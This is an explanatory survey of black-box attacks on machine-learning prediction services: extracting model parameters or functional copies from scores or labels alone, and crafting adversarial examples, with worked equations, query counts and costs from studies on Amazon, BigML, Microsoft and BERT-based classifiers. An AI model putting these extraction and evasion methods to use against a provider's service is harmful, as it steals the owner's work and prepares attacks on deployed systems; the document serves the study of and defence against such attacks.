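# Attacks on Machine-Learning Services Without Labelled Data: What Output-Only Access Gives and What It Withholds

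## What the attacker can see and what the attacker lacks

A prediction service lets customers use a machine-learning model that stays on its owner's computers. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and gets back the model's output. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on such systems, ask what a hostile customer could learn or steal with only this access.

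A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, has 1,000 of them. To build a classifier, a developer normally needs labelled data, which are inputs paired with their correct classes. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes labelling as usually expensive. An attacker can avoid this expense by sending unlabelled inputs to a prediction service, which returns a label for any input it receives. The target model then serves as a labelling oracle in place of human annotators. How much the expense of labelling still protects the developer from rivals who cannot pay for it depends on what the service returns and on what the attacker lacks besides labels.

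### Queries and answers

The attacker considered here has output-only access to the target model (the model behind the service), which means the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Each input sent is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker can afford or the provider allows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, regard these "black-box" attacks as the most practical, because the attacker uses the interface that the provider built for ordinary customers.

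Inside a classifier, the last step of the computation produces one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for $N$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

These are the scores, which people commonly read as the model's probabilities for the classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A provider can decide how much of this to pass on, and Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers (the title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge"), distinguish three kinds of answer:

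- A label-only answer names the predicted class and gives no number. A face-recognition tool that reports "match" or "no match" works this way.
- A top-few answer gives the labels and scores of the $k$ highest-scoring classes. If $k$ is 1, the customer sees the predicted label and its score.
- A full answer gives the scores of all classes.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) adds the case of a service that exposes raw logits, which matters mainly for attacks on the model's parameters.

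Top-few answers are probably the most common. Google's Cloud Vision service uses tens of thousands of labels, as Suya and colleagues note, and an ordinary customer has no use for a score on each one. Clarifai returns scores for at most 200 classes. Full answers, which score every class, make more sense when there are few classes. They also suit an unusual setup in which the attacker has the model on their own hardware, locked inside an encrypted enclave, and can query it without limit.

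### Four ways of having no labelled data

Papers on these attacks often state that the attacker has no labelled data. This can describe at least four situations, which differ a good deal in how much the attacker still has to find.

In the mildest case, the attacker has plenty of in-distribution inputs (the kind the target model is meant to handle) and lacks only the labels, which the service supplies. Jagielski and colleagues tested this case with a target model trained on a billion Instagram images that no outsider could obtain. Their attacker had the 1.3 million public photographs of ImageNet, without their labels. They consider this assumption natural, since a thief presumably has their own data to classify and would like to stop paying for each answer.

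An attacker may instead have unlabelled inputs from a different domain than the model's. Suya and colleagues give the example of using ImageNet to attack a medical image classifier. An ordinary classifier assigns any input, however unrelated, to one of its classes, so this attacker also gets labels. But a diagnosis for a photograph of a bus may reveal little about how the model handles X-rays.

Some attackers start with no inputs. In data-free extraction, the attacker trains a neural network, called a generator, to produce artificial inputs. The target model labels them, and the attacker uses the labels to improve both the generator and a copy of the target. The missing labels are a small part of the difficulty here, because the attacker also has to create every input and use a query to label it.

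An attacker with no data may still download a public pretrained model. Suya and colleagues count this attacker's data as zero, but they grade its quality by the data behind the pretrained model, since the attacker draws on that data indirectly. This seems right, and it weakens some claims in the literature. If the public model is an ordinary image classifier, somebody paid for labels, and the attacker inherits the benefit. Such an attack shows that the attacker needs no labelling budget, but not that labels are unnecessary.

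### The true label and the target model's label

Every input $x$ has a true label $c(x)$, the label a competent annotator would assign. The target model gives $x$ a label $f(x)$, which may be wrong. An attacker who queries the service receives $f(x)$, not $c(x)$.

If the target model is right on 95% of inputs, about one in twenty of the free labels it provides is false, and a copy trained on them may learn the mistakes. This is a nuisance for someone who wants a good classifier. But if the goal is to learn how the target model behaves, $f(x)$ is the right label even when the model is mistaken, and human annotation would be worse.

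Attacks that try to fool the model involve both labels. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Formally, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some bound $\epsilon$, such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq c(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $\|\delta\|_p$ is a measure of the size of the change. In the targeted version, which is harder, the attacker picks a false label $\hat{y}$ in advance and needs $f(x+\delta)=\hat{y}$. Suya and colleagues point out that published evaluations rest on two conventions here: researchers assume that a small change leaves the true label alone, so that $c(x+\delta)=c(x)$, and they start from inputs that the target model classifies correctly. Under the second convention $f(x)=c(x)$ at the outset, and the attacker can read the true label off the service's own answer.

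### What attackers want

An attacker with output-only access may have any of five goals. Three are to obtain a copy of the model good enough to use in its place, the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), or adversarial examples. The other two are to learn whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data (membership inference), or what the training records contained (reconstruction). Vassilev and colleagues class making adversarial examples as a violation of the system's integrity and put the other four goals under privacy, using the single term "model extraction" for obtaining information about the model. The copy and the parameters deserve separate treatment because a copy can behave much like the target model while having a different architecture and entirely different parameters.

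Attackers can also pursue one goal as a step towards another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes how a successful extraction can help an attacker create adversarial examples and recover training data. The attacker can inspect the copy, compute with its parameters and test it without limit, so it serves as a substitute on which to prepare an attack on the real model. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish theft, where the attacker wants to use the copy or avoid paying for the service, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to compromise the target's security or privacy later. For theft, the copy only needs to give correct answers, but for reconnaissance it needs to match the target's answers, even when those are wrong.

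### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Two measures express this difference. Let $g(x)$ be the label that the copy gives to $x$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the inputs come. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = c(x)\,]$$

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct label, and fidelity is how often it gives the same label as the target model, even when that label is wrong. Jagielski and colleagues show how the two can conflict, using a target model that separates red crosses from blue dots with a line and gets four points wrong. A copy with a slightly different line that gets the same four points wrong has perfect fidelity on those points. A second copy that sorts every point correctly has perfect accuracy but lower fidelity. The thief would prefer the second copy, even though it resembles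 the target less.

A copy's accuracy and its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the target model, do not determine each other. Suppose the target is right on 95% of inputs and the copy agrees with it on 90%. The copy is least accurate if all the disagreement falls on inputs that the target gets right. It is then wrong on those 10% and on the 5% where it repeats the target's errors, so its accuracy is 85%. The copy is most accurate if it corrects all of the target's errors, which account for 5 points of the disagreement. The other 5 points must fall on inputs that the target gets right, where the copy is wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. A fidelity of 90% is therefore compatible with any accuracy between 85% and 95%. Conversely, two models that are each right on 95% of inputs may agree on as few as 90%, if their errors never coincide.

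Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy of a target model that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The copy agreed with the target on 87.37% of the test images. Those two figures imply that the copy's accuracy was between about 83% and 92%, and the measured value was 86.51%.

A fidelity figure also means little unless one knows which inputs it was measured on. When the same researchers trained copies of a clothing-image classifier, the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. Fidelity on ordinary inputs may be enough for membership inference, which concerns real records, but an attacker who wants adversarial examples needs agreement on altered inputs, where it is harder to get.

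The limit of high fidelity is functional equivalence. Write $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ for the full outputs of target and copy, scores included. The copy is functionally equivalent to the target if

$$G(x) = F(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } x$$

Functional equivalence between two neural networks covers even inputs that no customer would send. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether it holds is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has both networks' parameters, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected.

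An attacker who sees only outputs cannot recover the exact parameters of a common neural network, however many queries they make, because many sets of parameters produce identical outputs. For example, a neuron with the ReLU activation function passes on positive values as they are and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, has no effect on the outputs either. "Exact parameters" in this literature therefore has to mean exact up to such changes.

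### Which situations researchers have studied

Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks from the literature of 2014 to 2023, 102 of them published at major conferences, and sorted them by what each assumes about the attacker. All of the attacks aim to produce adversarial examples against image classifiers, so the classification covers one of the five goals. It has four axes: whether the attacker can query the target model and adapt to the replies; how detailed the replies are; how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data in content or classes; and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. Pretrained models form a subdivision. By convention, attacks that use no data go in the category for scarce data without overlap.

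The axes combine into 24 cells. In the table, "none" marks a combination for which Suya and colleagues knew of no attack.

| Overlap of the attacker's data with the target's | Amount of data | No queries | Label only | Top few scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Too little | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| No overlap | Enough | none | none | none | none |
| Partial | Too little | studied | none | none | one attack |
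| Partial | Enough | none | none | none | none |
| Complete | Too little | studied | studied | none | studied |
| Complete | Enough | studied | studied | none | studied |

Half the cells are empty, and eight of the twelve gaps are in the two rows where the attacker has ample data that resemble the target's only in part or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant situation in practice. Anyone can gather many roughly similar images from the internet, but hardly anyone can sample from a company's private training data. The column for top-few scores contains only one attack, although many services return their results in that form. After running their own experiment, Suya and colleagues suspect that this gap is partly technical and that existing methods do not carry over easily.

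An empty cell does not mean a provider is safe, because an attack that needs only labels still works on a service that returns scores, and an attack that needs no data still works for an attacker who has some. It is unknown how much the extra resources would help in these cases. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Suya and colleagues place a 2019 method under scarce data without overlap. The method trains a generator of adversarial changes for use across different image domains, and since training a generator usually takes many inputs, it arguably belongs a row lower.

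None of the map's axes shows whether the attacker's data are labelled, which is a more awkward limitation for this report. This matters less in the three columns with queries, because the attacker can use the target model to label whatever inputs they have. In the column without queries, the attacker must get any labels from annotators, public datasets or someone else's model.

Work since 2023 has narrowed the main gap but not closed it. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has a reference model with a different architecture from the target's, and auxiliary data that share neither the distribution nor the labels of the target's training data. The attacker uses these to learn which few directions of change tend to matter to classifiers in general, then queries the target only with changes in those directions. This made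 existing attacks markedly more efficient, even when the auxiliary data were pictures of faces and the target classified birds. But the method can work with as few as 1,000 auxiliary images and relies on the reference model, so the results do not show what an attacker could do with millions of roughly similar images. Outside image classification, *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) reports that an attack on models that rank texts in a search engine was weaker, but still effective, when the substitute model was trained on queries from another distribution.

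The top-few column appears to have changed even less. The "top-K" in the title of *GSBA^K* (2025) refers to the attacker's aim of changing the target model's $K$ highest predictions, not to a service that returns only a few scores. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark that compares 29 query-based attacks, divides them into those that use scores and those that use only the predicted label. It has no separate category for attacks that use only the top few scores, which is what many commercial services return.

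## How much a label reveals and how much a score adds

A service that returns only labels gives customers less information than one that returns scores, and a provider might hope this protects the model. For simple models, the difference in information can be calculated.

### A limit set by counting

If a service has $k$ classes, each label is one of $k$ possible answers and carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information. That is 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten. An attacker who sends $Q$ queries can receive at most $k^Q$ different sequences of labels. This remains true if the attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, because those answers determine what a given method asks next. The attacker can therefore reach at most $k^Q$ different conclusions. To identify one model with certainty among $M$ models that all behave differently, the attacker needs

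$$k^Q \ge M, \quad \text{that is,} \quad Q \ge \frac{\log_2 M}{\log_2 k}$$

Suppose a network with ten classes has a million parameters of 32 bits each, which allows $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings. If every setting labelled inputs differently, an attacker would need at least 9.6 million labels to be sure of identifying the right one. Many settings produce the same labels, so the true figure is lower. But the bound still rules out identifying a large, arbitrary model exactly from a few thousand labels.

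It does not rule out a good approximation. Two models that differ on one input in a million count separately in $M$, although a single copy could approximate both well. Trained models are also not arbitrary, and an attacker who knows the task can dismiss most settings before sending any queries.

The gap between exact and approximate copying is easiest to see in a halfspace, a two-class model whose boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) note in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that describing a halfspace with $d$ features to within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ bits, so an attacker needs at least about that many labels. For 64 features and an error of one in 10,000, that is roughly 850 labels. Making the error ten times smaller adds only about 210.

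This is a minimum, and the actual number of queries can be much higher. If one class covers only a share $p$ of the inputs, an attacker who tries ordinary inputs needs about $1/p$ queries to find one example of it. A fraud detector that flags one transaction in 10,000 would return thousands of identical answers before its first flag. An attacker who already holds a few examples of the rare class can skip this search.

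Being able to invent inputs can also help the attacker. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for halfspaces with a rare class, a learner who can only choose examples from a given pool does hardly better than one who gets labels for random examples, unless the pool is exponentially large. A learner who can ask about any point does much better. Prediction services usually allow such queries, whereas a human annotator would struggle to label an arbitrary point.

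### Solving for the parameters from scores

Logistic regression, a common model for two-class problems, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and an intercept $\beta$, and turns the sum into a score $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

This can be turned round:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The attacker knows the input $x$ and the score $p$, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough if no equation is redundant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this equation-solving attack against the machine-learning services of the time in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

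Three queries that return scores are enough to recover a whole logistic regression model with two features. If the attacker queries $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and receives the scores 0.731, 0.881 and 0.500, the log-odds are 1, 2 and 0, up to rounding. The log-odds at $(0,0)$ equal the intercept, so the intercept is 1. Moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ raises the log-odds by 1, so the first weight is 1. Moving from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ lowers them by 1, so the second weight is −1.

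The attacker needed no labelled data or real inputs for this, since random points work just as well. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on how much data the owner paid to collect and label. For the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues trained on their own machines, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' scores matched the originals' almost exactly. With more than two classes, the equations are not linear, but standard numerical methods solve them, and 260 queries were enough on average.

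They then attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, and told the affected companies in February 2016. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost about 7 cents. Copying a model built on a census dataset of 48,842 people took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Some of those queries were needed because Amazon sorted numerical features into bins before passing them to the model, and the attacker first had to find the edges of the bins. Each copy agreed with its target on every tested input.

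BigML's models were decision trees, which test an input's features in sequence and end at a "leaf" with a label and a confidence value. That value does not vary smoothly with the input, so there are no equations to solve. But different leaves often have different confidence values, so the attacker can use the value to recognise the leaf. Changing one feature at a time shows where an input crosses from one leaf to another, and the attacker reconstructs the tests from these crossings. This took 1,150 queries for a tree that graded credit risks and 4,013 for one built on a survey about steak. The method used the service's acceptance of inputs with missing features. Without such inputs, the credit tree took 1,722 queries.

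These results concern small models on the services of a decade ago. They show that the cost of labelled data gave the owners of such models no protection once the service returned precise scores.

### Finding the boundary from labels

Suppose the same service now returns only "positive" or "negative". The attacker can still find the boundary between the two classes by bisection. They start with one input on each side, query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it by a factor of 1,024.

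In the two-feature example, the model is positive at $(0,0)$ and negative at $(0,3)$. With ten queries between these points, the attacker can locate the boundary crossing within an interval of about 0.003 around $(0,1)$. A second search in another direction gives another crossing at $(-1,0)$. These two points determine the line $x_1 - x_2 + 1 = 0$, so the attacker can predict every label.

No number of labels will reveal the scale of the weights, which determines how fast the model's confidence grows with distance from the boundary. A model with weights 10 and −10 and intercept 10 has the same boundary as one with weights 1 and −1 and intercept 1, so the two models agree on the label of every input. At $(0,0)$, however, the first returns a score of 0.99995 and the second returns 0.731. A copy made from labels can therefore have perfect fidelity without being functionally equivalent to a target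 that computes scores.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) described this kind of search for linear classifiers with any number of features, long before prediction services were common. The method starts with one positive and one negative input and changes the first input's features, one at a time, to match the second's. The feature whose change flips the label must have a non-zero weight. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the attacker can set this weight to 1 or −1. The attacker then bisects along this feature to find a point very close to the boundary, and takes one more step of known size to reach a point at a known distance from it. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature must move before the label flips. The further it must move, the smaller its weight. The number of queries per feature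 grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted.

When a learner picks any point and asks for its label, learning theorists call the request a membership query, which is unrelated to membership inference. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) showed formally that any algorithm that learns a class of models from membership queries is also an extraction attack on that class, with the same number of queries. One such algorithm recovered a boundary in 64 dimensions to an error of one in 10,000 with 900 label-only queries, which would have cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices. The counting argument gives a minimum of roughly 850 queries, so little improvement was possible. On a smaller medical dataset, the same algorithm needed fewer than half the queries of Lowd and Meek's method and found the boundary more precisely.

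Some services return an explanation with the label, which can make the search unnecessary. A counterfactual explanation gives the customer the nearest input that would have received the other label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites a result by Otto and colleagues that one such explanation can reveal all the parameters of a linear classifier, if the service measures "nearest" by ordinary distance or another smooth measure. In the two-feature example, the nearest boundary point to $(0,0)$ is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and the line joining the two is perpendicular to the boundary, so the customer knows a point on the boundary and its direction, which together determine it. Withholding scores therefore does not protect such a classifier if the provider offers these explanations.

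### What withholding scores costs the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same kinds of model with and without scores. When they had only labels, their best general method was to train a copy on the answers so far, query the points where the copy was least certain, and retrain. This worked little better than random queries for the network in the last row of the table. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copies agreed with their targets on test inputs.

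| Target model | With scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, full agreement | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, full agreement | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, about 99.2% |

Lowd and Meek's more exact method took about 2,050 queries on the two-class models, 50 times as many as equation solving. A gap of about this size is unsurprising, since a score with 16 significant digits, as Amazon returned, can hold about 53 bits of information, compared with one bit for a two-class label.

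Whether a factor of 20 to 100 protects a model depends on the price of a query. At Amazon's rate of $0.0001, the label-only attacks on logistic regression would have cost between 8 cents and about $3 on average, too little to deter anyone. The attack on the network would have cost about $11. More queries might have produced a closer copy, but Tramèr and colleagues thought it unclear whether the attack would then be cheaper than paying to use the service as intended. Decision trees also took more queries to copy. Without scores to tell the leaves apart, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 244,188 queries for a tree that had taken 18,323 with scores, and they obtained a copy of similar accuracy rather than the exact tree.

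Providers can also round the scores instead of removing them. For logistic regression with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. In the two-feature example, rounding to two places gives scores of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.50, and the recovered weights are 0.998 and −0.995. Rounding distorts the log-odds more when the model is confident. A score rounded to 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the log-odds could be anything from 4.2 to 5.3. Rounding was a better defence for most of the classification trees, where even keeping three or four decimal places gave many leaves the same value.

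A provider could go further and make the labels themselves unreliable. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues had the service flip 40% of its labels at random, extracting the 64-dimensional boundary took 36,546 queries instead of 900. Those queries cost only $3.65, and honest customers would abandon a service with that many wrong labels long before the attacker did.

All these figures are for attackers who want a faithful copy. Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who only wants to get a spam message past a filter by changing as few words as possible. Their filters had almost 290,000 features, each recording whether something was present in the message. Bisection is impossible with such features because they have no intermediate values, and Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can change the label is NP-complete. They also proved that an attacker can find a message that passes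 with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of queries. In their experiments, an attacker who drew on the 1,000 most common words needed a median of 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against another, both far below the number of weights in the filters. The medians exclude runs in which the method failed to start, which were 16% of runs against one type of filter and 28% against the other. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to some curved boundaries, again without reconstructing them.

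An attacker who wants only an accurate classifier may lose even less by seeing only labels, since copies trained on scores, on the target's labels and on true labels have performed almost equally well. An attacker who wants the exact parameters loses the most. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted networks with up to six hidden layers of 16 neurons from labels alone, with over 98% agreement. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that a necessary step in such attacks can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

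## Copying a model with unlabelled real inputs

Attacks on small models recover the parameters by solving equations or searching for a decision boundary. Modern image and language classifiers have millions of parameters, so an attacker who wants a working copy rarely tries to recover them. The attacker usually trains a new model on the target's answers, as a developer would train one on human labels.

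### Query, train, compare

The attacker gathers unlabelled inputs, sends $Q$ of them to the service and stores each input with its answer. These pairs become the training set for the copy. If $s_i(x)$ is the target's score for class $i$ and $\hat{s}_i(x)$ is the copy's, training adjusts the copy's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{n=1}^{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(x_n)\,\ln \hat{s}_i(x_n)$$

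which is smallest when the two models' scores match on every query. If the service returns only labels, the attacker sets $s_i$ to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. This loses some information. Scores of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "fox" show that a picture is close to the border between two classes, and the bare label "cat" does not.

Researchers then compare the copy's answers with true labels to measure its accuracy, and with the target's answers to measure its fidelity. An attacker without labelled data could measure only fidelity.

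The attacker must also decide where to get inputs, whether to choose them at random, and whether to start the copy from random weights or a public pretrained model's. The inputs determine which parts of the target's behaviour the answers reveal. A good selection rule may reduce the number of queries needed, and good starting weights leave the copy less to learn.

Most of the experiments on these choices date from 2018 to 2023, but their methods are still in use. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses two attacks throughout, Knockoff Nets (2018) and the plain procedure above. It generously assumes that the attacker holds 20% of the dataset from which the target's training data also came. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, assumes that attackers typically have little or no access to the target's training data and must query with other data or generated inputs.

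### Unrelated photographs

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attacker could copy an image classifier using photographs unrelated to its task. They sent 3.4 million pictures from the public collections ImageNet and Microsoft COCO to each target and kept only the predicted labels. One target recognised seven facial expressions, another sorted objects into nine classes, and a third decided whether a satellite image showed a pedestrian crossing. They also attacked Microsoft's commercial Emotion service.

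For comparison, they trained copies on a smaller set of images from the task itself, again labelled by the target, and trained ordinary networks on the same images with their original labels. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Task | Target | Copy from unrelated photographs | Copy from task images | Copy from both | Network trained on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
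| Objects | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Crossings | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 92.8% |
| Microsoft's service | 35.1% | 34.1% | 35.4% | 34.8% | not tested |

Networks trained on the target's labels performed better than networks trained on the original labels for the same task images. Correia-Silva and colleagues suggest that a model's predictions, including its mistakes, may be more useful for copying it than correct labels.

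The results for unrelated photographs need some qualification. ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, birds and ships, so it is related to the task of classifying everyday objects. Every copy had the same architecture as the local target and started from pretrained weights, which for the facial-expression task came from a face-recognition model. Correia-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks also had few classes.

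In the attack on Microsoft's service, labelling the 3.4 million photographs took four days and cost $342, and the copy reached 97% of the service's accuracy. But the service was right on only about a third of the test images, so this result does not show that the copy gives the same answers as the service. Two models with such low accuracy could disagree on every image, and the study did not measure fidelity, which is how often they agree.

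In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) targeted four image classifiers that made finer distinctions. The classifiers sorted images into 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 indoor scenes and five grades of diabetic eye disease, respectively. The attacker did not know the target's architecture, its training data or what its classes meant, and drew queries from either 1.2 million ImageNet pictures or 550,000 Flickr photos in the OpenImages collection.

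Orekondy and colleagues measured what share of each target's classes also occurred in ImageNet and OpenImages. For the general objects, the shares were 42% in ImageNet and 44% in OpenImages. They were 15% and 6% for the indoor scenes, 1% or less for the birds, and zero for the eye scans. Randomly chosen pictures still produced copies that performed well, even when the copy had a different architecture from the target. The researchers also made what they call a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. In the version published the following year, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) report that in their experiments the approach of Tramèr and colleagues, which was designed for much simpler models, did no better than chance.

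Attacks that use real photographs also need fewer queries. Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), while attacks that generate all their own inputs need millions.

The starting weights may account for part of this success. Orekondy and colleagues started both targets and copies from weights trained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-tested the attack, and the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that in this re-test it worked across different architectures, provided both models were pretrained.

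### Text that makes no sense

For language models, the inputs can be even less related to the task. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked classifiers built on BERT, a language model whose weights are public. To fine-tune BERT for a task, a developer typically adds a small network and continues training the whole model on labelled examples. The attacker did the same, but used the target's answers in place of the labels.

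One set of queries consisted of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, with a little more structure for some tasks. For a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For question answering, the attacker made each question by drawing random words from the passage, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark. A second set used real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs, but the attacker built the questions in the same way.

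The table shows the results when the attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples. Costs are based on Google's prices at the time, and some are estimates because Google did not sell the exact service. The score for finding answers in a passage is F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
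|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |

The attack on yes-or-no questions was weak, since always giving the more common answer would have been right 62.1% of the time. With fifty times as many queries, which cost $516, the copy was right 72.7% of the time.

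Withholding scores made little difference. When the service returned only labels, the Wikipedia copies lost between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on the three tasks where Krishna and colleagues tested this. A smaller query budget did not always hurt much either. With a tenth of the queries, the Wikipedia copy of the sentiment model still reached 89.6% accuracy, but the copy trained on random words fell to 75.9%.

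A sentiment model fine-tuned on a tenth of the true labels reached 90.4%, slightly more than the copy made with the same number of Wikipedia queries. Pretraining had already reduced the number of labels this task needed, so the attacker avoided less labelling than the size of the original dataset suggests.

### Why unrelated inputs can work

In many networks, the earlier layers turn any input $x$, related to the task or not, into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and a final layer gives each class $i$ a weighted sum of these features. The scores then satisfy

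$$\ln\frac{s_i(x)}{s_j(x)} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot\phi(x) + (b_i - b_j)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and intercept for class $i$. Suppose the attacker's copy already computes the same features. The equation is then linear in the unknown weights, as it was for logistic regression, and $h$ features require only $h+1$ queries with exact scores for all classes, provided the queries vary the features in enough directions. Nothing in the equation requires $x$ to be a real example of any class. A picture of a chair can help to reveal the weight that a bird classifier gives to curved edges.

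This case is idealised because fine-tuning changes the features as well as the final layer. The attacker's public model therefore only approximates them, and real attacks need far more queries. But the idealised case explains why a shared starting point helps so much. Krishna and colleagues confirmed that pretraining on the attacker's side made extraction easier.

Pretraining also affects how much these attacks depend on human labels. The image copies used weights trained on ImageNet, a dataset that people had labelled. BERT learned by filling in missing words in ordinary text, which requires no human labels. An attacker who copies a BERT classifier by querying it with random words therefore relies only on the target owner's labelling work.

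Unrelated inputs have to produce varied answers. If a two-class service gives the same label to 99% of an attacker's inputs, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when both labels are equally common. Krishna and colleagues mention earlier attempts to copy deeper image networks with random noise, which failed because one class dominated the answers. Photographs usually produce more varied answers, but some classes may still be rare. Microsoft's Emotion service predicted "contempt" for fewer than 60 of the 3.4 million photographs in the Copycat study, and Correia-Silva and colleagues dropped that class from their copy.

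Much of a model's response to nonsense depends on chance in its training, so not every answer to a strange input is worth learning. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models that differed only in their random starting point. The models' answers matched closely on real test questions, with an average F1 of 90.4 between pairs, but the figure fell to 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Queries on which the five models agreed were much better training data for a copy than those on which they disagreed, especially when there were few queries.

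### Commercial platforms

In most of these experiments, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, instead attacked the services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Face++. They copied models that recognise facial expressions and models that classify the sentiment of a text. For unlabelled inputs of the right kind, they used 80% of a public dataset and kept the remaining 20% for testing. Unless stated otherwise, the copies started from random weights.

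Fidelity ranged from about 63% to 85% across services and datasets. With one set of faces, which supplied about 12,000 queries, the copy of Microsoft's model agreed with the original on 84.0% of test images, and the copy of Amazon's agreed on 63.5%. Amazon's model sorted faces into eight expressions instead of the usual seven, which may explain part of the gap. Its unknown training data and its processing of inputs and scores may also have contributed.

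The results also depended on the test images. Fidelity to Amazon's model was highest on a dataset of posed, exaggerated expressions, which are easy to tell apart. The copy made from those faces did not generalise to other datasets, and its accuracy was the lowest of all. High fidelity on such a test is weak evidence of how the copy would handle ordinary faces.

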